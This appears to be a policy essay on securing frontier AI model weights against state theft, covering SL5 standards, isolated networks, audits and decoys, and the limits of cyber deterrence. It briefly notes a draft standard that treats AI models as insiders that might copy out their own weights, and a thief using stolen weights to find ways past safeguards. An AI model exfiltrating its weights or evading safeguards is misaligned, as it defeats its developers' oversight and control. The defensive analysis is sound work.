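The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a research network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, where only tested and approved code can run. A physical limit caps how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers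 have to travel on encrypted drives.

These rules would slow research. Training one model across several sites requires exchanging huge amounts of data between them, and the draft concedes that such training may prove infeasible. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before running new code on the weights. Chip makers would need years to add some of the required features. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks.

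Nobody has yet published a good measurement of how much isolated networks slow staff down, but Anthropic is working on one. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, and it postponed the first phase of its study from May to September to work on more ordinary security improvements. By October it had built prototype environments to measure the slowdown and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but it had done little on the physical security that isolation would also require.

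The timetable is a problem even if the money is available. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the models most worth stealing would exist for a year or two before anyone could protect them at SL5.

### Can a file in daily use stay secret?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

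Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes American intelligence agencies, Google and Iran's nuclear programme. The public record probably understates the danger, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes such operations as the work of organisations of a thousand or more people, which include saboteurs, logistics specialists and agents who recruit insiders as well as hackers.

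The optimists' best argument is that weights are unusually large for a secret. A spy can memorise or photograph a war plan, but a frontier model takes up terabytes. Most staff need only the model's answers, not the weights, so a laboratory could limit outgoing data enough to make copying the weights very slow. If the file is 2 terabytes and only 5 gigabytes a day can leave, a thief needs 400 days to get it out. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would still leave the laboratory 100 days to notice the theft.

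RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, perhaps because a busy service's legitimate output can exceed the size of the weights. Suppose a public service produces a trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, at about four bytes each. That is 4 terabytes, twice the size of the stolen file in the example. A limit on the whole service would either let the weights through or disrupt the service, though limits on individual servers would work better. Limits are also much more practical for a model that only a few hundred researchers use, because it produces far less output.

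Whether a laboratory can keep a model's weights secret depends a good deal on who uses the model. RAND's SL5 exempts models in public service from complete isolation, and the task force's design covers training, research and internal use. Neither is likely to protect a heavily used public model from the strongest states. But thieves have most to gain from unreleased models, which a laboratory can more easily isolate. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

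Even an isolated network has weak points. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security because each one reduces an intruder's chance of success. If the intruder has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But if there is also a 10% chance of a way around every layer, such as a forgotten copy on another server or an administrator whom a foreign service has recruited, the overall chance with eight layers is a little over 10%. Adding more layers hardly reduces it. RAND therefore warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Staff vetting is a serious gap for the same reason, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can do it well enough without government help.

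Even SL5 might not deter a state. RAND defines it as security that could plausibly stop *most* top-priority operations. A laboratory that stopped seven in ten would meet that definition, but each attempt would have a 30% chance of success. A campaign that costs $1 billion and targets weights worth $10 billion needs only a 10% chance to break even. Such campaigns may also cost states less than they seem to, because states can reuse tools and access from earlier ones. SL5 would prevent many thefts, but a determined state would still have good reason to try.

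### Making thieves believe in the defences

Security deters only attackers who know about it, but laboratories have good reasons to keep the details secret. Anthropic removes parts of its security roadmap before publishing it, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. General assurances are safe to publish but unlikely to persuade attackers, because a laboratory with poor security would say the same. To be convincing, a laboratory has to offer evidence that a poorly secured one would struggle to fake.

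An independent audit can give would-be thieves some evidence of a laboratory's security without revealing the details, because the auditor inspects them in private and publishes only a grade. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important priorities in the field. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. A foreign intelligence service may also suspect an American auditor of grading American companies too generously.

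Publishing audit results can invite attacks as well as deter them. From the reviews reported in December 2026, any foreign intelligence service could learn that two leading companies were probably not ready to defend against it. If companies published only good results, thieves could guess that those that published nothing had done badly. Public audits therefore deter best after a laboratory has fixed its worst weaknesses. Until then, a private audit helps the laboratory improve its defences just as much without revealing the gaps.

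Nevo proposes a tougher test, in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the laboratories every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. A laboratory that withstood the attacks could announce the result without explaining how. The government would have a motive to exaggerate how secure the laboratories were, so thieves would be more likely to believe the results if it sometimes reported that a laboratory had failed.

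Published standards are a weaker signal. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST 2026). Publishing a design need not help attackers much, since good encryption depends on a secret key, not a secret method. But a thief can learn from a standard only what a careful laboratory would do, and an auditor still has to check that a particular laboratory does it. Existing standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A thief could take one of those instead of the finished model.

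Failed break-ins are probably the most persuasive signal, because the thief doesn't have to take anyone's word for them. But only the service that failed learns the lesson directly, and its managers may not tell the political leaders who approve the next attempt. The laboratory can inform other states by publishing an account, but this may show the intruder how it was caught.

The incidents that became public in 2026 mostly revealed weak defences. The Next Web reports that a lapse left a path to several Anthropic models open for weeks, and that the company learned of it only from an outside tip, then contained the problem within 90 minutes. A foreign intelligence service would care more about the weeks of exposure than about the quick response.

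Unlike most defences, decoys may work better when thieves know about them. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone touches them. A thief who knows this can't be sure whether a file is real or whether opening it will expose the operation. But anyone with suitable chips can run a stolen model to see whether it works, so the main effect of decoys is to raise the risk of detection.

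All of this is reasoning about what ought to persuade a thief. Only the thief's own government knows whether any of it has.

### Making the stolen file worth less

Denial of benefit depends less on signalling, because a state already knows how many chips and engineers it has. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less efficient. The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't measure China's total capacity against America's.

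The effect of a chip shortage depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. If Colossus 2 could run a million copies of a model at once, a site with 7% of its capacity could run 70,000. That might not be enough to serve the public in a large country, but it is far more than an intelligence agency needs for most purposes. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 per billion. Even if a newer model cost a hundred times as much to run, a billion tokens would cost under $500,000.

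Many of the most worrying uses of a stolen model need little computing power, so limits on chips would hardly affect them. A state could use the model to look for flaws in a rival's software, sort through intercepted messages or advise a small weapons team. It could also study the weights to find ways past the safeguards on the version still in public use.

Automated AI research needs much more computing power. A state would need chips to run many copies of the model, and more chips to run the experiments those copies proposed. Google's framework warns that a fully automated AI researcher could quickly lead to far more powerful systems in the hands of someone with "adequate computational resources". A chip shortage therefore limits the most valuable use of stolen weights, although a government could move chips from other projects if it thought the gain was large enough.

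A thief also needs skilled people to put a stolen model to work. A state with strong AI companies already has them, so a lack of staff would mainly hold back less advanced countries. The weights alone would also be less useful if, as Google expects, AI speeds up research mainly through systems of models built into a company's working methods. But a thief inside the network may take the software too, and some research secrets are small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND has since drawn up a separate five-level scale for protecting such secrets and lists 44 ways of stealing them.

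Slowing a theft also makes the stolen weights less useful, even when security eventually fails. If a model leads the field for a year and a limit on outgoing data makes copying it take 100 days, more than a quarter of that lead will have passed before the thief can run it.

A more ambitious approach is to make stolen weights useless outside approved hardware. The task force's design encrypts the weights and decrypts them only inside an approved chip. *AI Security Priorities* lists a tamper-proof module for storing weights among its ten most important projects, which suggests that such protection is far from routine. Thieves would then target the keys, or the weights as the chip decrypts them. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might extract the data by combining several individually permitted operations.

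Open-weight models also reduce the value of stolen ones, because there is little reason to steal a model when a comparable one is free to download. In tests of intelligence and weapons work reported by Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, open-weight models typically fell between the company's mid-range Sonnet models and its top Mythos class. Their availability therefore leaves little reason to steal an older or mid-range model, but it does less to protect the newest models and much less to protect those a company keeps for its own research. Releasing more open models to discourage theft would be self-defeating if they were dangerous, since anyone could then download them.

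### AI that finds security flaws

In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra met its critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used test of hacking skill.

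Attackers don't need the strongest models to benefit. Publicly available ones can already carry out sophisticated attacks, sometimes in minutes, and people without much technical skill can use them to attack thousands of systems at once, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. Anthropic (2026) reviewed misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and found that the danger came mainly from AI letting attackers work faster at every stage of an operation, against more targets and with fewer people, and less from new ways of exploiting flaws.

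This makes RAND's scale harder to interpret, because the study defined its attacker classes by what each could do in 2024. If AI lets a criminal group do what once took an intelligence agency, security built to stop the criminals of 2024 may no longer stop those of 2026. The most capable states probably gain less, since they already have expert hackers, but more states may now be able to attempt a serious theft. If campaigns cost less, theft is also worth attempting at a lower chance of success.

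Defenders have the same tools, and AI laboratories get them first. A company can use its strongest model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities for months before outsiders have anything comparable. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could secure their software. IAPS's *After Mythos* argues that this kind of restricted access helps defenders only if government agencies share information about threats quickly.

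However, flaws must also be fixed once they are found. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). A laboratory can repair its own code quickly, but it also runs a lot of code written by others. Similarly, Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, because defenders have to test and approve each change before they install it.

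The balance may improve for defenders over time, because attackers cannot exploit flaws that have already been fixed. AI could also help defend against human spies. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI check them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The task force's draft treats models as possible insiders that might try to copy out their own weights, and finds that much the same protections work against them as against foreign states.

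A laboratory's head start lasts only while its best model stays inside the company. A state that stole the weights of a model like Astra could use the model to look for flaws in the defences around its successor, and would need few chips to do so.

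## Deterrence by punishment: why scholars doubt it works against cyber espionage

Many scholars of cyber conflict doubt that threats of retaliation deter spies. Governments will be tempted to make such threats anyway, because even very good security may leave a determined state with a worthwhile chance of stealing a frontier model. The scholars formed their doubts by studying break-ins at ministries, banks and arms manufacturers, years before anyone worried about model weights. Their doubts also apply to model theft, because copying a file and leaving the original in place is espionage.

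Specialists distinguish computer network exploitation, in which an intruder copies information, from computer network attack, in which the intruder disrupts or destroys something. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye writes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (winter 2016/17) that exploitation is far more common. A victim can't always tell the two apart, because an implant that copies files may later be able to wipe them.

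RAND analyst Martin Libicki was one of the first to examine the subject at length. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), he asked mainly whether a state could deter hackers by threatening to hack them back. Nye objects that a government can respond to an intrusion with any tool it has, including sanctions and criminal charges. Libicki had accepted that milder measures might be wiser, but most of the difficulties he found apply to those measures too.

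The sceptics' case has five premises, though no single author lists them all.

### 1. The victim often doesn't know

A government can't punish a theft it hasn't noticed. Libicki observes that victims rarely discover exploitation until someone investigates, and even then they may find only part of it. In 2007, German officials discovered that intruders had been copying data from the chancellery and several ministries, apparently for the Chinese army. The officials stopped a transfer of 160 gigabytes but could not establish how much the intruders had already taken. Not knowing the full loss also makes it hard to choose a fair penalty, which ought to reflect everything the thief took.

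The best reply is that deterrence can work even when the chance of detection is low. Libicki notes that when the penalty is much larger than the gain, people refrain from crimes they might well get away with. Spies also can't judge their own risk very well, since they don't know how good the victim's investigators and informants are. In *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) add that exposure alone can damage a state's reputation, so fear of discovery may deter a little even without a threat of punishment.

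This reply gets weaker as detection gets rarer. In the earlier example of a model worth $10 billion, the victim had a 50% chance of detecting the campaign, and the thief had to expect a loss of at least $16.25 billion to be deterred. With a 10% chance of detection, the figure would be $81.25 billion. Libicki doubts that harsher penalties can make up for infrequent punishment beyond a certain point, because harsh penalties look disproportionate and a state of equal standing may treat them as aggression.

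### 2. The culprit is uncertain, or nobody can prove who it was

Intruders can pass their traffic through servers in several countries, hire criminals or plant clues that point to someone else. Investigators who find the right computer still have to work out who gave the orders. After hackers stole 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia. Nye writes that by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

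Good investigations are also slow. Libicki thinks that retaliation delayed for years hardly deters, because by then the thief's government may have changed or the two countries may have become friendlier. Other states, and the thief itself, can't tell whether a government is taking its time or doesn't intend to act. Deterrence is harder still when there are several suspects. In a model by Baliga and colleagues, an attacker that becomes more aggressive draws suspicion away from the others and so emboldens them.

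*Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that even after investigators have identified an attacker, its culpability is hard to judge because cyber operations run in several stages and serve several purposes.

Nye replies that attribution is a matter of degree and that a government has three audiences with different needs. To convince itself, it can use informants and intercepted messages as well as technical evidence. The attacker knows what it did but not how much the victim has found out. The public, at home and abroad, is the hardest to satisfy. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it held back its evidence and many technical experts doubted the claim. Some of the doubt faded after a press leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source. Private security firms now publish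 attributions of their own, so governments don't always have to reveal their methods.

A government can punish a thief secretly, without making its case to the public. Libicki calls this sub-rosa retaliation and considers it tempting but dangerous. An intelligence agency that never has to defend its evidence in public may overstate it. If the government punishes the wrong country, the real thief may work out who retaliated and tell that country.

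Attribution may also be easiest in the most serious cases. In *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, Blagden (2020) points out that as attacks become more severe, fewer suspects are capable of them and victims become more determined to respond. In a 2015 article on attribution that Nye quotes, Jon Lindsay similarly concluded that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else."

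### Coercers reveal what they want, but thieves don't

Blagden, who teaches at the University of Exeter, also has a more ambitious answer to the attribution problem, arguing that a victim can deter an attacker without knowing who it is. A state that uses hacking to coerce has to make clear what it wants the victim to do, and this reveals something the state values, which the victim can then threaten.

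Blagden's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010. Iran could not be sure whether the United States, Israel or one of their allies was responsible. But all the likely suspects cared about the security of America's allies in the Middle East, so Iran could threaten that security without knowing which of them was to blame. Blagden acknowledges that this method can harm states and civilians who had nothing to do with the attack.

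Spies make no demands that would identify them at the time of the theft. Blagden accepts this but argues that they may reveal themselves later by using what they stole. China incorporated stolen data on the American F-35 fighter into its own aircraft and radar. If it stole designs for quieter submarines, a sudden improvement in its fleet would suggest the theft, but it would lose the benefit of the designs if it held back the improvement to avoid suspicion.

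This dilemma is much milder for a thief with a stolen AI model, who can use the model's answers while keeping the model itself hidden. A software flaw found by the stolen model looks like one found by a human expert or a home-grown model. Faster progress in the thief's AI research might arouse suspicion, but it could equally come from distillation, open-weight models or the work of the thief's own scientists.

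Even if the theft were discovered, its motive would give a government little to threaten. The government could infer only that the thief wanted a better AI model, as do all the victim's rivals, most of its allies and many criminals. To threaten that interest without knowing who the thief was, it would have to do something like restrict chip sales to every suspect. Blagden's argument is somewhat stronger if the thief later uses the model to extract concessions from another state, because the thief would then have to make a demand.

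### 3. States accept espionage and practise it themselves

Libicki wrote that states look like fools or hypocrites when they threaten to punish others for what they do themselves, unless they are powerful enough to get away with it, and he doubted that even the United States was. He cited anonymous American intelligence officials who said they routinely broke into the networks of potential enemies and had stolen sensitive information. Soesanto (2022) notes in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, a critical review of the field, that Edward Snowden's leaks showed long-standing allies also spying on each other.

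States sometimes protect this freedom deliberately. At the beginning of the space age, President Eisenhower declared that a satellite passing over another country's territory was not trespassing. According to Libicki, he did so partly to set a legal precedent for spy satellites.

Governments treat espionage as a crime at home and a normal activity abroad. Siebens and Pytlak think this is why governments avoid the severe penalties that might deter it, since any penalty they established could later be used against their own spies.

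The reply is that a government may tolerate spying in general and still object to its scale, brazenness or purpose. The United States has tried hardest to draw a line based on purpose.

### Spying for security and stealing for profit

American governments have said that they spy for political and military reasons but do not steal trade secrets to help American companies. They argued that commercial theft undermined fair trade and cost the economy enormous sums. China and other countries long rejected this distinction and treated commercial espionage as part of ordinary spying. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing intellectual property. In September 2015 President Xi Jinping accepted the distinction in an agreement with President Obama.

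The distinction between stealing trade secrets and spying for national security is convenient for the United States. A country whose companies already lead in many technologies has less to gain from stealing trade secrets than a country trying to catch up. A government that regards economic development as a matter of national security may not see a difference between the two. Still, the distinction lets the United States condemn some spying without condemning its own.

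Charging foreign officers has also occasionally let American courts punish a spy. Belgian police arrested Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him to the United States six months later. In November 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets from American aviation companies. Soesanto presents the case as evidence that such charges can produce results, though only because Xu travelled to a country that would hand him over. Hackers who work from their home country can avoid extradition by not travelling to such places.

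Model weights fit the distinction badly. They are a company's most valuable trade secret, but they can also help an intelligence service find flaws in foreign software. Under the American rule, whether the theft is acceptable depends on what the thief wants the weights for:

| What the state does with the weights | Does the American rule forbid it? | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Its intelligence service searches foreign software for flaws | No | Probably not |
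| Its weapons laboratories use the model for design work | No | Probably not |
| A state institute uses it to speed up AI research in general | Unclear | Perhaps, if progress jumps |
| A national AI company builds a product on it | Yes | More likely |

The break-in could be identical in all four cases. The thief may not have decided how to use the file when it steals it, and could start with the first use and later move on to the last. If investigators caught the thief immediately, its government could claim a security purpose, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

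A rule about targets would avoid this problem. Nye argues that states can't sensibly ban types of malicious code, because the same program may have innocent uses, but they could agree to leave certain targets alone. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from governments with significant cyber capabilities focused on protecting some civilian targets from attack. States could similarly agree not to copy the weights of one another's frontier models, whatever the purpose.

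American agencies would then also have to refrain from stealing Chinese weights. The country with the best models would lose least from such a promise, and its spies could still study a foreign laboratory's progress without stealing its weights. But the country that was behind would give up more, so it would probably want something in return, and neither side could easily check that the other was complying.

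### 4. The harm is too diffuse to justify severe retaliation

A single act of espionage seldom causes visible damage. The harm usually comes from thousands of thefts over many years, each too small to justify a serious confrontation. Libicki identifies three obstacles for a government that wants to retaliate anyway.

A government that threatens to punish cyber espionage first has to explain what it objects to. Few governments will accept an objection to all spying, and an objection to excessive spying requires someone to define "excessive". The government then needs a threshold for retaliating. What the stolen information cost to produce is a poor guide to the harm, since the victim still has the information. Finally, the government has to find out whether retaliation worked, which is difficult because the other side may promise to stop but keep spying, or angrily refuse and then stop.

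Libicki expected retaliation mainly to make the spies more professional. They would remove the traces of their intrusions, drop the less valuable targets and concentrate on the best ones. This might be a modest success for a country that suffers thousands of small intrusions, but it could make matters worse for an AI laboratory, because the weights of a frontier model would be among the last targets a spy agency dropped.

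Victims are often reluctant to respond. Nye reports that some companies would rather write off stolen intellectual property as a cost of doing business than risk reprisals in a foreign market. Even disruptive attacks may not seem worth a response. Soesanto describes a 2011 American military war game in which the team playing the United States suffered several cyberattacks before any conventional fighting began and did not retaliate. One player called the attacks annoying but not crippling.

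A government can, however, respond to the accumulated harm from many incidents with a proportionate penalty. Siebens and Pytlak report that analysts now pay more attention to long campaigns and less to single incidents. NATO's members have agreed that the cumulative effects of hostile cyber activity could amount to an armed attack, though copying information is unlikely to qualify.

Some penalties would be well suited to commercial theft. Nye mentions proposals to bar imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets and to let victims sue the foreign companies that benefit. Applied to AI, such measures could keep a product built on stolen weights out of the American market, denying the thief part of the expected profit. They would not deter an intelligence service that sells no products.

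### 5. Constant contact leaves no line to defend

Cold War deterrence protected recognisable boundaries. It worked as long as Soviet tanks did not cross into West Germany, and a crossing would have been obvious. Computer networks face constant intrusion attempts, so deterrence has no similar peace to preserve. According to Nye, the Pentagon alone reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial.

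Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2017 that deterrence is not a credible strategy for cyberspace. Soesanto traces the idea to a 2016 article by Harknett and Emily Goldman, who described cyberspace as a place where the attacker never goes away. A defender can win individual encounters, but the contact continues and both sides keep adapting. Threatening an opponent to keep them from starting makes little sense when they started years ago and have never stopped. Fischerkeller and Harknett were also unimpressed by sanctions, criminal charges and public blame. They thought governments used these because they couldn't credibly impose heavier penalties, and that adding more weak penalties still left the response weak.

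*Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (Harknett and Nye, 2017) continued the argument. In his original article, Nye had already said that the nuclear comparison sets the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention because one failure would be a catastrophe, whereas deterrence of crime succeeds if there is less crime than there would otherwise be.

Siebens and Pytlak think governments are partly to blame for the lack of a clear line. Many governments have deliberately left their thresholds vague, hoping opponents would be cautious. Siebens and Pytlak argue that opponents have instead kept probing to see what they could get away with. They think a government should first decide which behaviour it wants to deter, and that trying to deter everything will almost certainly fail.

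States have mostly avoided cyberattacks on each other that would amount to acts of war, so there may already be an unwritten line against them. Soesanto is wary of this argument because the attacks may be missing due to deterrence, their difficulty, or a lack of interest in carrying them out. Treating their absence as proof that deterrence works is circular without separate evidence of what held the attackers back.

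### Entanglement and norms

Nye lists four ways to discourage harmful acts in cyberspace: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Some theorists would not call the last two deterrence, but Nye considers the label less important than the effect.

Entanglement means that two countries depend on each other so much that an attack would hurt the attacker too. In 2009, Chinese military officers wanted their government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank warned that this would be costly for China, and the government took its advice. This restraint doesn't depend on attribution, because the attacker suffers even if nobody identifies it. Nye expects entanglement to restrain major economies such as China more than isolated ones such as North Korea.

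Soesanto finds no example of entanglement working in cyberspace. North Korea depends heavily on China, but hackers with suspected links to the North Korean government have targeted Chinese security researchers, apparently to steal their techniques. Entanglement is also poorly suited to deterring the theft of weights. Cutting off another country's electricity may hurt its trading partners, but copying a model leaves the laboratory working normally. A thief may even want the laboratory to do well so that it produces better models to steal.

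A state that breaks a norm loses standing with other states even if nobody retaliates, but those states have to know who broke it, so norms depend on attribution in a way that entanglement doesn't. Norms also take a long time to develop. In the 1950s, American commanders regarded small nuclear weapons as more or less ordinary, and military advisers twice recommended using them in Asia. Eisenhower refused, and a strong taboo developed over the following decades. When Nye wrote, he thought most norms for cyberspace were still at the first stage, in which a few governments and organisations promote an idea and hope others will adopt it.

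### Persistent engagement

Fischerkeller and Harknett wanted governments to act rather than rely on threats. They proposed persistent engagement, a strategy in which a government continually operates against its opponents' networks, looking for ways to disrupt their activities and gain an advantage. US Cyber Command, the part of the American military responsible for cyber operations, adopted much of this thinking in 2018.

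Around that year's midterm elections, it messaged people working for Russian military intelligence and temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda online. In 2020 it corrupted files that controlled Trickbot, a large network of hijacked computers, to reduce the risk to the presidential election. Its commander told the Senate that it had carried out more than two dozen operations against foreign interference in that election.

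The effects seem to have been temporary. Soesanto notes that the Internet Research Agency and Trickbot recovered, and he can't tell from public evidence whether the operations deterred anyone. He also finds that the known operations don't match the theory well, because they were separate strikes timed to disrupt particular campaigns. The Iranian group Oilrig also recovered after somebody, perhaps the CIA, published its tools and a list of its victims in 2019. It reused some of the old tools and, from July of that year, produced a series of new ones.

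Blagden also worries that a state that expects to lose its hacking tools to an American operation may use them first.

However, even a temporary setback for attackers could help considerably in protecting model weights, because the weights lose value as the model ages. The defender also needs only to find a group that is preparing a theft, rather than prove who committed one. Finding such a group is still difficult, but it uses ordinary intelligence methods and can happen before the weights are stolen.

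### Denial by striking the attacker's tools

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan thought that Fischerkeller and Harknett had given up on deterrence too quickly. In *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (2021), they agree that threats of punishment borrowed from nuclear strategy suit cyberspace badly. They propose a more active form of denial than stronger defences, in which a government would attack its opponents' hacking tools, the servers they work from and the organisations behind them, so that they expect to fail.

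Borghard and Lonergan take the idea from theories of conventional war, and in practice it differs little from persistent engagement. Soesanto points out that their closest real example is "defend forward", an American policy that rests on persistent engagement. But under persistent engagement, an operation succeeds if it disrupts the opponent, even if the opponent soon tries again. Borghard and Lonergan also want the opponent to conclude that trying again is pointless.

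It would take a lot of disruption to persuade a thief that a frontier model is not worth stealing. Suppose that American operations triple the cost of a campaign from $50 million to $150 million and reduce its chance of success from 20% to 15%. For a model worth $10 billion, the thief's expected gain falls from $1.95 billion to $1.35 billion, which still makes the campaign very attractive. Such operations would do more in combination with strong security. If security had already reduced the chance of success to 2%, tripling the cost would cut the expected gain from $150 million to $50 million.

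One form of this approach needs no attribution. Nye mentions in a footnote that a victim can publish the code an intruder used, so that software companies can fix the flaws it relied on. The intruder, whoever it is, then loses tools that may have been expensive. Since November 2018, Cyber Command has uploaded samples of foreign malware to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share them. An AI laboratory could do the same after a failed break-in, penalising the intruder even if no government wanted to respond. The penalty is shrinking, though, as AI makes new flaws cheaper to find.

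### The case for restoring consequences

By 2025, Siebens and Pytlak had concluded that governments were relying too heavily on defence. They give two reasons why denial deters hackers less than it deters armies. An army that fails in an attack loses soldiers and equipment, while hackers may lose only a few tools. A failed intrusion can even help the attacker, because it reveals something about the defences. (Microsoft, which spends heavily on defending its customers, paid for the study.)

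They want governments to say more precisely which acts they will punish and to agree on common standards of evidence. Groups of allies would then respond together with sanctions, criminal charges or countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may commit in response to another state's breach of international law, as long as it doesn't use force. Countermeasures would be a doubtful answer to weight theft, because the victim state would first have to show that the copying was a breach, and states disagree about how the law applies in cyberspace.

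Milder penalties have a poor record. By early 2022 the United States had imposed cyber-related sanctions on nearly 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but Soesanto saw no decline in those countries' activities against it. The British government admitted in its 2022 cyber strategy that its approach did not yet seem to have fundamentally changed attackers' assessment of the risks. Siebens and Pytlak concede that countries named in public accusations don't appear to have held back much afterwards.

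Exposing hackers appears to have worked at least once. In 2017 an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth exposed members of the hacking group APT3, which then disappeared. Soesanto knows of no other group that has vanished entirely after exposure, and most change their methods instead.

Siebens and Pytlak blame the poor results on governments applying penalties inconsistently and explaining them badly. Fischerkeller and Harknett would say that governments choose weak penalties because they can't credibly impose strong ones. The existing record can't settle the disagreement, because no government has tried severe and consistent punishment for cyber espionage. But it does show that a few more of the usual sanctions are unlikely to stop a state that badly wants a frontier model.

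### Which doubts apply to stolen weights

The objection that harm is too diffuse weakens the most when applied to the theft of frontier models. Stealing one file from one company can do serious damage in a single night, so the government doesn't have to add up years of small losses to justify retaliating. It may still struggle to estimate the harm, which depends on what the thief does with the model and how soon competitors catch up.

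The lack of a clear line is also less of a problem, because "do not copy the weights of a frontier model" is far easier to understand than "do not spy too much", and a state either has the file or doesn't. But the line is harder to apply earlier in the operation. An intruder in a laboratory's email system may be after the weights, the company's plans or an employee's private life, and a government that punished every such intruder would again be trying to deter all cyber espionage.

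The theft of a frontier AI model is somewhat easier to attribute than other cyber espionage, because few states can carry out the most sophisticated operations and fewer still have the chips to make full use of the model. The victim's government would also presumably assign its best investigators and informants to such a serious theft. But a less capable state could buy the model from criminals or recruit an employee of the developer, and the evidence that convinced an intelligence agency might still be too sensitive to publish.

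States tacitly accept espionage, and this remains a serious obstacle to punishment as long as the thief keeps the weights inside its security services. The United States would be objecting to something its own agencies might do if a rival had the better model. Its complaint would be much stronger if the thief passed the weights to a company, because that would break a rule that China accepted in 2015.

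Detection remains just as difficult. Victims have more reason to retaliate when the stolen model is more valuable, but the thief also has more reason to work slowly and keep the result secret. Threats of punishment are therefore most promising against later actions that others could see, such as publishing or selling the weights or building a commercial service on them.

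## Credibility: would a threat to retaliate for AI theft be believed?

Suppose a government warns that it will punish any state that steals a frontier model's weights. A state steals them anyway, and investigators identify it with confidence. The government now has to decide whether to carry out its threat, a decision the thief had to predict before stealing the weights. In the earlier worked example, the government had a 30% chance of retaliating against an identified thief, which made retaliation the least likely of the steps leading to punishment. The thief's prediction depends largely on what the victim would gain by retaliating after the theft.

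### The victim's choice after a theft

Retaliation does not undo the theft. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, through lost exports, more expensive imports and whatever the thief does in return. A government that considered only the current theft would often do better to protest and do nothing more, and a thief who expects this will ignore the threat. Game theorists call a threat credible only if the side making it would have an interest in carrying it out once the theft had happened. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the same test for promises, but note that real governments may believe commitments that fail it.

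If the thief were China, it would probably retaliate if punished. In July 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry told the United States to stop threatening Chinese AI firms with sanctions and promised "necessary measures" against actions that harmed China's interests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Chinese leaders would also have public support. A survey of 2,506 people, described in China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, found that the public would back retaliation against new American tariffs or export sanctions even if it hurt China's economy. Respondents most favoured restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. People in China may answer such questions cautiously, but the result is consistent with the ministry's statement.

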